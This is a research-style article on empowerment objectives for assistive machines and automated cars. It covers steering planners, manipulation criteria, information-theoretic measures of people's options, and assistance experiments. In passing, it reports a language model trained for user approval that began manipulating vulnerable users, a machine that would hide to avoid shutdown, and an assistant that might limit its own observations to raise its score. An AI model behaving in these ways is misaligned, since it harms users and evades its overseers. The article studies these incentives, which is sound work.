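# Human empowerment as an objective for assistive machines and automated cars

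## How does helping someone keep their options differ from steering them?

A machine with human empowerment as its objective tries to preserve or expand what the people around it can do, whatever they then choose. Researchers have tried this objective on assistive robots and language models, and a closely related one on automated cars. Most machines that work near people instead pursue a goal of their own, such as reaching a destination quickly, or try to work out what a person wants and help them get it. Both kinds usually need to predict how people will behave, and a machine that can predict people's responses can also choose actions to bring about a particular response. Much of the interest in empowerment comes from the hope that a machine scored on people's options would have less reason to steer them in this way.

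An automated car in the right-hand lane of a motorway has to move left. A little way behind it, in the left lane, a woman is driving at 30 metres per second. If the car pulls out now, it will be 15 metres in front of her and doing 25 metres per second, so the gap will close in three seconds unless she reacts.

One sort of planner predicts that the other driver will brake, since she would rather slow down than crash. Her braking would make the merge safe and quick, so the car cuts in. This is steering, which means choosing an action because of the response the machine predicts from a person. A car that pulls into a wide gap and happens to make somebody ease off the accelerator has not steered them, because it did not choose the move based on that response.

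Another kind of planner compares the other driver's options before and after the merge. Before it, she can hold her speed, accelerate or brake. After it, she has to brake to avoid a collision. The planner counts the two lost options against the merge, regardless of which of the three she was going to choose, so the car waits for a longer gap or merges behind her.

### A planner that counts on the driver to brake

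Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) took the steering approach in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They argued that ordinary automated cars predict where other drivers will go and then keep out of the way, which makes their driving defensive and hard for other people to read. But a car's movements also change what the drivers around it do, and the researchers proposed using that influence.

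The *state* is the planner's description of the situation at one moment. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the doctoral thesis that gives the method in full, describes each car by its position, heading and speed. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens at each moment, so that a collision scores badly and progress towards the left lane scores well. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for a machine or a person. A *human model* is the machine's prediction of what a person will do in a given situation.

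Write $x$ for the state, $u_R$ for the car's planned steering and acceleration over the next few moments (R for robot), and $u_H$ for the driver's. The planner considers a candidate plan $u_R$ and asks the human model for the driver's best response to it, which is whatever maximises her own reward $R_H$:

$$u_H^*(x, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

It then scores the candidate by the car's reward, with her predicted response filled in, and keeps the plan that scores highest:

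$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big)$$

The car carries out only the first step of that plan and then plans again, so it can correct itself if she does something else.

To illustrate the substitution with invented numbers, suppose the car gets a reward of 10 for moving into the left lane at once, 6 for moving there after a wait, and −100 for a crash. A planner that treats the woman as a moving obstacle that will continue at 30 metres per second predicts a crash if the car cuts in, so it waits and gets 6. A planner that fills in $u_H^*$ predicts that she will brake, so it cuts in and gets 10. The road is the same in both cases, but the second planner treats her braking as something the car can bring about. Sadigh describes the car as having direct control over its own actions and indirect control over the driver's.

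The planner finds good plans by adjusting a candidate in whatever direction raises the score, and the formula for that direction shows exactly where the steering comes in:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}$$

The last term is what the car gains by changing its own motion while the driver carries on as before, and the product in front of it is what the car gains by changing her motion. If $\partial u_H^*/\partial u_R$ is set to zero, the planner goes back to being the cautious one that treats her as a moving obstacle. Sadigh calculates this derivative from the fact that no small change to the driver's best response would improve her reward, working out how that response must shift when the car's plan changes. Other things equal, the shift is larger the more her reward depends on what the car is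 doing, so a driver who cares more about avoiding collisions is easier for the car to influence.

Two simplifications make this workable. The car and driver are playing a game in which each tries to influence the other, but solving that game is far too slow, and people do not compute game-theoretic equilibria while driving. Sadigh therefore assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and responds to it, so the car leads and the driver follows. The model also assumes that the driver correctly foresees what the car will do over a few seconds. Sadigh concedes that this approach would not work against an adversary.

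### What the cars did to drivers

The human model scored driving on staying on the road, keeping to the middle of a lane, speed, heading, and distance from other cars. The weight of each feature came from recordings of one person driving in a simulator among automated cars on preset routes.

Sadigh then tested the planner on ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals and watched a two-dimensional view from above. In the comparison runs, the car had a reward much like a driver's own, for avoiding collisions and making good speed. In the other runs, Sadigh added a term for influencing the driver. When the added term reduced the car's reward by the square of the driver's speed, the car pulled in front of the drivers, and they drove significantly slower than in the comparison runs. When the term concerned the driver's sideways position, the car straddled two lanes and drivers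 moved into the third. At a crossing, the car backed up slightly and significantly more drivers went through first. The drivers' behavior changed in the intended direction, but not exactly as the model predicted.

This was a small study in a crude simulator, and the car affected drivers because Sadigh had written those effects into the reward. It shows that a car can steer drivers when its objective rewards it for doing so. More tellingly, Sadigh and colleagues report that the car also merged in front of someone when it was only trying to reach its own goal faster. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues compares the two merges. A car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while a car that expects the driver to brake merges ahead. In a later version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) found that accounting for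 the driver's response when planning was more efficient than treating the driver as an obstacle.

Drivers steer each other all day, so it isn't obviously wrong for an automated car to do it too. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), defines social interaction on the road as a sequence of acts in which people take account of each other's actions and reactions. It notes that traffic law forbids collisions but doesn't specify how to make a gap in a queue. A car that never counted on anybody to yield might wait a long time at the end of a slip road. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, presents this influence as a good thing that makes cars more assertive and, in many settings, safer. *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, a Carnegie Mellon thesis, later extended the idea to language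 models whose words steer a conversation towards a safe outcome, such as staying within a shopping budget.

The worry on the other side is partly about manners and partly about mistakes. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), from the same line of robotics research, observes that cars with game-theoretic planners "are starting to become more aggressive" and proposes a formal notion of courtesy as the remedy. In February 2016, a Google self-driving car had an accident while merging. Google explained, in a statement quoted in Hackaday's *the predictability problem with self driving cars* (2016), that the test driver had expected a bus to slow or stop. The car had apparently made the same prediction. That car was not running Sadigh's planner, but any such planner could fail the same way. If a plan is safe only because the other party will give way, an error in the human model leads to a collision.

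### Guessing what people want

The usual way to make a machine helpful is goal inference, in which the machine guesses what a person wants from what they do, then helps them get it. An assistance game formalises this. The person and the machine share a reward that only the person knows, and the machine has to learn it from the person's behaviour while acting on its best estimate so far. This is appealing because nothing in the machine's objective competes with the person's.

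Inferring what a driver wants still requires a model of how people act, as Sadigh's method for learning about drivers shows. The method, inverse reinforcement learning, recovers a reward from the behaviour it produced. It assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of a stretch of driving rises exponentially with the reward it earns the driver. A planner can use this assumption either to predict driving from a known reward or to estimate the reward from observed driving. An error in the model of how people act therefore becomes an error in the estimate of what they want. For example, if the model leaves out distraction, a distracted driver who fails to close a gap looks like one who is happy to let others in.

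Asking people directly what they prefer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sadigh also had people say which of two driving clips they preferred, and inferring a reward from their answers again required an assumption about how preferences produce answers.

Inferring a person's goals can also require some steering. The 2018 car would inch forward at a junction because the other driver's reaction gave information about their driving style or attention. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) simulates a fast driver stuck behind an automated car. The driver can go no faster than the car, so a planner that only observed them would infer that they wanted to go at that speed. The planner in the simulation instead tests what speed the driver prefers. If the driver turns out to like going fast, the planner brakes in front of them beside a wide gap in the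 next lane, and they change lanes. This arguably helps the driver, but the planner does it by blocking their way.

In a textbook assistance game, the person's reward stays fixed, so the machine gains nothing by trying to change it. But real people's preferences change, sometimes because of the machine helping them. If the machine is scored on how well it satisfies the preferences a person ends up with, it can also raise its score by steering them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

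### When steering becomes manipulation

Roboticists use the word "manipulate" loosely. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), automated cars influence drivers to form arrangements that fit more traffic on the road, and optimising the car's reward can "implicitly *manipulate*" the human driver's actions. This is steering, but manipulation in the stricter sense is influence that bypasses a person's own judgement, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness.

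*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses three criteria from research on manipulation by AI systems: incentive, intent and covertness. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would serve its objective, as when a recommender system does better if its users become more predictable. It intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This does not require a human-like mind, but it separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Influence is covert if the person does not notice it or how it works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) relies almost entirely on covertness, defining manipulation as an AI system covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a useful proxy that sometimes misleads,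 which seems right, because an offer timed for when a gambler is at his weakest can be perfectly visible and still bypass his judgement.

The merging car meets the first two criteria, because its score improves if the woman brakes and its plan depends on her braking. Whether it acts covertly is less clear. She can see the car but not what it is optimising, as Sadigh's framework assumes. In the runs where the car's reward included slowing people down, they had no way of knowing that their speed was the target. That comes close to manipulation under the 2026 definition. It falls short under the stricter sense, since she brakes for the good reason that there is a car in front of her. Her judgement still works properly, though the car has left her less room. If the car had faked a swerve to make her believe in a danger that did not exist, it would have manipulated her.

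An objective contains a manipulation incentive if manipulating someone would earn the machine a higher score, whether or not the machine has learned to do so. If feints would get the car into the left lane sooner and its reward carries no penalty for them, the incentive exists even if the planner never discovers feints. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes taking a language model that had already had safety training and training it further to earn a thumbs-up from users. The score went up, and in rare cases the model began to manipulate particular users. Carroll's example is a man whose drug addiction appeared in the system's stored notes about him. The incentive was in the objective from the start of that further training but the behaviour came later, so a test that looks only for acts of manipulation could have passed the model early on.

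### The claim for options

The case for an objective based on people's options is a claim about incentives in this sense. The objective doesn't require a machine to guess what people want, and it gives the machine no reason to change what they want. The merge takes away the same choices from the woman in the left lane whether she is late for a hospital appointment or out for a drive. If a machine could persuade her to prefer going slowly, a goal-inference machine might then find her easier to satisfy. A machine that counts the things she is able to do would gain nothing by persuading her, because the count would stay the same.

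A planner can preserve a driver's options without an estimate of what she wants, but it still needs a model of what she could do. That depends on her car, her reflexes, and perhaps whether she has noticed the empty lane to her left. The planner also needs a way to count her options that ignores trivial differences, because she can turn the wheel to any of a thousand slightly different angles, and hardly any of the differences affect where she ends up.

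## How can a person's range of options be measured?

A measure can ignore trivial differences between actions by counting the outcomes a person can bring about. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) turned this idea into a quantity they named *empowerment*. They give the extreme case of an agent that can take a hundred different actions but perceives the same result every time, and so has no control over the world. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has two options.

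Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general rule for an animal or robot that doesn't yet know what to do. They suggested that it should go where it has the most control, much as an Othello player does well to keep many moves available. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) instead used the measure for assistance, with a machine that tries to raise a person's empowerment.

In one illustration, a person faces four doors that a robot operates. Door A is too small for her, and door D leads to the same place as door C. She wants to go through C. A robot that guesses her goal might wrongly choose B and open only that door. A robot that raises her empowerment opens both B and C, since also opening A or D would not increase her empowerment further.

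Suppose she makes a single move. She can try any door or stay where she is, and if she tries a door that is shut or too small, she stays where she is. With B and C open, she can end up in three places.

### From actions to outcomes

Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Here the two quantities are her move, $A$, and the place where she ends up, $S$:

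$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid A), \qquad H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

$H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(S)$ is how unsure an onlooker is about where she will end up, and $H(S\mid A)$ is how unsure he still is once he knows her move. If she is equally likely to stay, take B or take C, he starts with $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits of uncertainty and learning her move removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1.58 bits. If a revolving door replaces the doors and sends her into B or C at random, whatever she does, he starts with one bit of uncertainty and learning her move removes none of it. The mutual information is then zero, because her move has no effect on where she goes.

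A person who always takes door C also scores zero, because the onlooker has nothing to learn. But B is open and she could use it. Klyubin and colleagues therefore take the largest value over all the ways she could choose:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A\mid s)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is her present situation, $A$ is now a sequence of $T$ actions, and $S_T$ is the state after the last of them. The horizon $T$ is the number of steps into the future that the measure covers. The probabilities $p(A\mid s)$ are hypothetical. The measure uses them to find how much difference her actions could make, and she need never act that way. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. She could use the doors to send a message to someone who sees only where she ends up, and with three places to choose from, she can send one of three messages.

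Her empowerment is 0 bits with every door shut, 1 bit with B open, and 1.58 bits with B and C open. Opening A and D as well leaves it at 1.58. Because empowerment is a logarithm, the bits from independent choices add. If she could also switch a lamp on or off wherever she went, she would have six possible outcomes and 2.58 bits, one more than without the lamp.

In the original version, the channel ends at the agent's own sensors, so empowerment counts only differences the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues show the effect with an agent on an endless grid that moves one cell at a time. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. With a box nearby that the agent can push, this rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. But if its sensor doesn't report the box's position, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits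 everywhere.

Du and colleagues end the channel at the state of the world rather than at the person's sensors. If the rooms behind B and C are so dark that she cannot tell them apart, she has 1 bit by the sensor version and 1.58 bits by the state version. A machine that uses the state version has to rely on its own description of the world, which may include differences that don't matter to her and leave out others that do.

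Empowerment also depends on the choice of horizon. In a ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that it ranged across the cells from 1 to 2.32 bits at a horizon of one step, and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits at ten steps. If the room behind C opens onto a corridor with ten more rooms, a one-step horizon does not count them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, also object that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes actions. For example, if the model treats going through C as one action, she has 1.58 bits at a horizon of one step. If it splits this into reaching for the handle, turning it and walking through, she has 0 bits.

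### Computing it

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum for small problems. It starts with a guess at how likely the person is to choose each action, then repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most from the average.

When all four doors are open, the algorithm starts by giving each of her five moves a probability of one in five. Two of them (staying, and trying A) leave her where she is, two lead to the room behind C, and only one leads to B. The mutual information is 1.52 bits. Since B is the least likely outcome, the algorithm raises the probability of the move that leads there to one third and lowers the other four to one sixth each. The three places are now equally likely, the mutual information is 1.58 bits, and further rounds change nothing. When outcomes are partly random, the algorithm usually takes many rounds to converge.

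The algorithm needs the probability of every outcome after every sequence of actions. With five possible actions at each step, there are nearly ten million ten-step sequences. Du and colleagues note that the method breaks down with long horizons or with many possible states and actions.

When nothing is random, the maximum is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach, so it can be found by counting them. In their grid experiments, Du and colleagues simulated 1,000 random runs and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. This can miss states that random behaviour seldom reaches. Counting states also ignores reliability. Suppose faulty doors take her to whichever of the three places she aims for eight times in ten, and to each of the other two one time in ten. She can still reach three places, so the count gives 1.58 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.66,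 because an onlooker who knows what she tried to do remains quite unsure where she went.

Counting fails when positions are continuous, because almost every run ends in a different state. In that case, Du and colleagues use variance to measure how widely the end states of random runs are spread. This is much faster, but it assumes that randomness is about the same everywhere and small next to the effect of the person's actions. As a check, they mapped the measure for a swinging pendulum and found that it peaks when the pendulum stands upright, as empowerment does. They also compared it with counting in a simulation where heavy blocks trapped a person in the corner of a grid and an assistant could move the blocks. With counting, the person reached a randomly placed goal in all 100 trials and took 5.24 steps on average. With variance, the person succeeded in 99 trials and took 8.79 steps on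 average. Du and colleagues attribute the failure to the cruder measure, which sometimes led the assistant to block the goal.

Variance measures the spread of her final positions, not the number of her options. In an invented example, the room behind B is one metre to her left and the room behind C is one metre to her right. If she picks among her five moves at random with B and C open, the variance of her final position is 0.4 square metres. Opening D raises it to 0.56, although D leads only to a room she could already reach, because more of her random moves now take her out of the starting place. If the robot opens only C, and the room behind it is four metres away instead, the variance is 2.56. A robot that maximises variance would here give her one distant room rather than two nearby ones.

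### What she could do and what she does

None of these calculations requires any knowledge of how she actually behaves. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, chose to include it. Their *effective empowerment* is the same mutual information without the maximum, computed for the way the person really acts:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

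In this formula, $\pi_H$ is the person's policy, $\pi_R$ is the robot's, and $a_t^H$ is the person's action at time $t$. The state $s^+$ occurs a random number of steps later, with sooner states more likely, so there is no fixed horizon. The factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1 and gives later moments less weight. Because the formula adds up influence over time, a robot can raise its score by helping the person reach a position where her actions will matter more later.

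Suppose doors B and C are open, and a person takes C nine times in ten and B the rest of the time. Her effective empowerment for that move is 0.47 bits. It would be 1 bit if she chose between them evenly and zero if she always took C, though the same doors are open in each case. If three doors are open and she never uses B, shutting B leaves her effective empowerment unchanged but lowers her empowerment in the older sense from 1.58 bits to 1. Myers and colleagues regard the dependence on behaviour as an advantage, because it directs the assistant towards states the person wants to reach and away from those she has no use for. The measure also suits assistants because they can observe how people behave but seldom how they might have behaved.

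Myers and colleagues estimate this quantity by training neural networks to distinguish the state that actually followed a given moment from states that followed other moments. One network receives the person's action and the other does not. The more her action helps to identify the real future state, the more it influenced that state, so the gap between the two networks' scores estimates her influence. The method needs no simulator or explicit model of the person, but it does need to observe her actions, which the researchers name as one of its main limitations. They also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might learn to do so to raise its score.

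Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, try to get by with less. They propose three measures of a person's *choice* in a state $s_t$:

$$DC = \big|\mathrm{range}(S_{t+n} \mid s_t)\big|, \qquad EC = H(S_{t+n}\mid s_t), \qquad IC = H\big(\pi_H(a \mid s_t)\big)$$

Discrete choice, $DC$, is the number of states a person might be in after $n$ steps, given how she behaves. Entropic choice, $EC$, is the uncertainty about which of those states she will be in. Immediate choice, $IC$, is the uncertainty about her next action. If she takes action C nine times in ten and action B otherwise, and the two lead to different states, then over one step her discrete choice is two states, and her entropic and immediate choice are each 0.47 bits. A machine can estimate discrete and entropic choice by observing which states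 she reaches, without knowing what actions are available to her.

Entropic choice and immediate choice can both mistake other kinds of variety for choice. Effective empowerment for a single move equals entropic choice minus $H(S\mid A)$, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once her action is known. If outcomes follow with certainty from actions, the two are equal. But entropic choice gives her a full bit for the revolving door, which she cannot control. If the robot opens D and she now splits her trips to the same room evenly between C and D, her immediate choice rises from 0.47 to 1.37 bits, though she has gained no new place to go. Franzmeyer and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that no two actions lead to the same state. This is often true of moving around a grid, but they say it often fails in complex settings.

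Measuring a person's options by the variety of states can count the helper's own movements as the person's choice. The state includes the helper's position, so a helper could increase the variety just by wandering about. One remedy is to measure the uncertainty about the state that remains once the helper's actions are known, which leaves only the variety that comes from elsewhere.

### Is a longer menu more freedom?

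All of these measures assume in some way that having more outcomes is better. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu examined that assumption in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990). They set three conditions for ranking sets of options by the freedom they offer. First, any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice. Second, two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone. Third, adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them ranks higher. They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three conditions is by the number of options in each set.

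The third condition fails on the four doors, although it looks as harmless as the others. A person who can take only door B is as free as one who can take only door C, because each has a single option. If both can also take D, they still count as equally free under this condition, even though the second person's doors, C and D, lead to the same room.

Empowerment avoids this objection because it counts where she ends up, so C and D count as one. This works only when the outcomes are exactly the same. If D led to the room next door to C, with the same furniture and view, she would have four outcomes and 2 bits of empowerment. The designer decides whether two rooms are similar enough to count as one when choosing how to describe the state, and that is a judgement about what matters to people.

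The economist Amartya Sen objected to the first condition, that all sets of one option are equal, because it implies that three awful options offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. None of the measures so far avoids this problem, because none takes into account which outcomes are good. Their defenders can argue that more options help with most goals. Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on a theorem by Turner and others about optimal behaviour. Roughly, if the futures that follow one action match only part of the futures that follow another, the second action is better for most possible goals. But a particular person's goal may be an exception.

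### Her chances of getting what she might want

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, complain that a number of bits has no clear meaning in terms of what a person can achieve. Their alternative, which is called goal-attainment power here, starts from a list of goals she might have. The machine doesn't need to know which goal is really hers. For each goal $g$ on the list, it calculates her capability $C_g(s)$, the probability that she would attain the goal if she pursued it, with a reduction for delay:

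$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ already satisfies } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$, a number between 0 and 1, is the cost of each step of waiting. If the world comes to an end state without satisfying $g$, the capability is zero. Her power is then

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

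Like Pattanaik and Xu, they derive the form of this sum from conditions it should meet. For instance, adding a goal she can never reach should change nothing, and her power in independent areas of life should add up. They also require that she have more power when she can choose between two certain outcomes than between two coin tosses. This preference for reliability requires the exponent $\zeta$ to be greater than 1.

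Let the goals be the three places she might want to be after her move, and ignore delay. If B and C are open and every move is certain to succeed, $I = \log_2 3 = 1.58$, which agrees with the simple count. If she reaches each goal with probability 0.8 and $\zeta = 2$, then $I = \log_2(3 \times 0.8^2) = 0.94$. With $\zeta = 1$ it would be 1.26, so a larger exponent penalizes unreliability more.

Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$ because it treats chance and control symmetrically. If chance decided which of the three places she ended up in, each goal would have a probability of one third and $I$ would be $-1.58$, as far below zero as it would be above zero if she had complete control. If she were certain to end up in one particular place whatever she did, $I$ would be zero. The argument is appealing, but someone who saw no reason to treat chance as a rival power could choose another value.

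Her 0.8 chance of success might come from faulty doors or from her own mistakes. With the faulty doors described earlier, empowerment is 0.66 bits. If the doors work but she picks the wrong one a fifth of the time, empowerment is still 1.58 bits, because the maximum is calculated as if she used her options as well as anyone could. Goal-attainment power is 0.94 in both cases.

The choice of measure affects how many options a machine would offer. Heitzig and Potham consider a person choosing among doors who tends to pick the right one but makes more mistakes as the number of doors grows. Suppose she is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the right door as any particular wrong one. Goal-attainment power with $\zeta = 2$ then peaks at 1.09 bits with six doors and falls to 0.65 bits with twenty, while empowerment keeps rising, to 4.32 bits with twenty. Goal-attainment power probably fits most people's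 experience of choosing a pension plan better.

The machine needs a model of how she would behave for each goal on the list, including her mistakes and what she expects other people to do. This is the kind of human model the merging car needed, except that it covers many possible goals instead of one. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in the behaviour model or the list of goals could produce "wishful thinking", in which the machine overestimates how capable people are.

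The list of goals can also distort the score. If somebody splits the room behind C into two goals, by the window and at the desk, her measured power rises from 1.58 to 2 bits. To avoid hand-picked lists, Heitzig and Potham consider making every possible state a goal, but the score then depends, again, on how someone describes the states. They also combine many people's scores into one, which requires further assumptions about fairness.

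### Measuring the machine's own reach

Two related measures came out of research on side effects, the damage a machine does on its way to a goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ as 1 if the machine is already there, and less the more steps it needs. If a step multiplies reachability by 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. They then penalise the machine for the average loss of reachability over all states:

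$$\text{Loss}(x, b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(b;y) - R(x;y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $N$ is the number of states, and $b$ is a *baseline*, the state with which the current one is compared. The formula averages over all states because a simpler penalty, for making the baseline unreachable, is at its maximum after any irreversible act. Under that penalty, a machine that has broken one vase could break a hundred more without increasing the penalty.

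Any machine that aims to preserve a person's options needs a baseline to compare them with, and the choice of baseline can change what the machine does. In one grid world, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, when nobody had eaten the sushi, the machine takes the dish off the belt. It loses that incentive if the baseline is instead the state that would have resulted had it done nothing on its last step.

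Turner and colleagues measure what the machine could achieve for a set of other goals, which they call attainable utility. For each of several extra reward functions $R_i$, they compare the most reward the machine could go on to get after action $a$ with the most it could get after doing nothing, $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The extra reward functions can be random. In Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, five random ones were enough, which they take as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal tends to go with the ability to pursue others. This gives some support to Heitzig and Potham's hope that a machine can do well with a broad list of possible goals, without knowing the real one.

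The absolute value penalizes the machine for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues wanted this because a machine about to be shut down would keep more abilities by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. But an assistant should not be penalized for increasing a person's abilities, for example by opening a door for her.

Both measures describe the machine's reach, which can be quite different from a person's. Suppose B and C are open, D is shut, and the robot shuts C. Counting only the three places as states, with each step multiplying reachability by 0.9, the person's loss is $0.9/3 = 0.3$, because she cannot open the door herself. The robot can reopen C, so it needs only one extra step, and its own penalty would be $(0.9 - 0.81)/3 = 0.03$. For a robot small enough to fit through A, the room behind it might even count as a gain, though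 she could never go in.

The table lists the information about the person that each measure requires. The last column gives her score when B and C are open, every door works, and she chooses C nine times in ten and B otherwise.

| Measure | What it needs to know about the person | Does it change with how she behaves? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Which actions she can take and what follows from each; in the original version, also what she can perceive | No | 1.58 bits |
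| Count of end states in random runs | Which actions she can take, and a simulator | No | 1.58 bits |
| Variance of end states in random runs | Which actions she can take, and a simulator | No | 0.4 m², with each room a metre away |
| Effective empowerment | A record of her actions and what followed | Yes | 0.47 bits |
| Discrete choice | Where she goes | Yes, if she starts or stops using an option | 2 places |
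| Entropic choice | Where she goes, and how often | Yes | 0.47 bits |
| Immediate choice | How likely she is to take each action next | Yes | 0.47 bits |
| Goal-attainment power | A list of goals she might have, and a model of how she would pursue each | Yes, with how well she pursues goals, but not with which goal she has | 1.58 bits |
| Relative reachability and attainable utility | Nothing, in the original versions | No | None: they score the machine |

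## Can machines be trained to widen people's options, and does it help them?

A designer can train a machine to widen a person's options by rewarding it for raising any measure of them. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and gradually learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Researchers have trained assistants to widen people's options in a grid of movable blocks, a spacecraft game and a cooking game, and have used a related method in a code editor.

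*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) was an early proposal for video game companions, the computer-controlled characters that support a player. Du and colleagues describe the companion's objective as a combination of the player's empowerment, the companion's own empowerment, and the influence of the companion's actions on the player. The last term encourages the companion to stay close enough to be useful. It is also an odd thing to reward, because a companion with more influence over a player can steer her more easily.

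Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, reversed that term so that it measures how much the person's actions affect the robot. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. The three quantities match these laws fairly well. A robot that preserves a person's empowerment has a reason not to injure her, since an injured person can do less, and one that preserves its own empowerment has a reason not to break itself. If the person's actions strongly affect the robot, she has some control over it, which is roughly what obedience provides in Asimov's laws.

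Du and colleagues regard both proposals as conceptual. They believe their own 2020 method was the first to use empowerment successfully to help real people.

### Moving blocks out of the way

Their method adds a term for the person's empowerment to whatever reward the assistant already has:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ is the assistant's state and $s_h$ is the person's. $R_{\text{original}}$ covers things the assistant should do regardless of what the person wants, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets how much the person's empowerment counts.

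Du and colleagues first tested the empowerment assistant on the grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and an assistant can move the blocks. The person heads straight for a goal, and the assistant observes her and the blocks but not the goal. They compared it with an assistant that used goal inference, giving each possible goal a probability and updating the probabilities after each of the person's moves. One version of that assistant treated every space on the grid as a possible goal, and another considered only two possible goals. The researchers ran 100 trials of each with randomly placed goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not arrived after 1,000 steps.

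| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Goal inference, two possible goals including the real one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, two possible goals without the real one | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Goal inference, every space a possible goal | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
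| Empowerment, by counting end states | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Empowerment, by variance | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

The step counts leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 steps for the long list cover only the half that succeeded. With a short and correct list, goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and nearly twice as fast from the centre, and Du and colleagues conclude that it is the better method in that case. An assistant without information about the person's destination spends time clearing routes she will never use.

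Goal inference failed when the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal and pushed a block on top of it. The person then stopped and waited next to the block, so the assistant learned nothing more about where she wanted to go, and both stayed there until time ran out. An empowerment assistant would move the block, because that would give the person one more place to go. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that switches to empowerment when goal inference gets stuck.

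The result depends partly on how passive the simulated person is. A real person whose destination had just disappeared under a block would probably point at it or complain, and the assistant could learn a great deal from either. Goal inference has also moved beyond fixed lists of goals. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), twelve people shared control of a robot arm with a system that used a particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses and revises them as evidence arrives. The system identified their goals more accurately than an earlier one, CASPER, and spent more of its time helping. *Assistron* (2026) infers a person's intentions with a model that connects images and language to robot movements. People used it to rearrange objects to match a picture the robot had not seen, and they spent half as much time actively controlling the robot as with a joystick alone. The 50% success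 rate from 2020 is therefore weak evidence of how well goal inference would work now.

### A copilot for landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues tested real people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people find it extremely difficult. A software copilot received each of the player's commands and replaced it only if its predicted reward was much lower than that of the best alternative.

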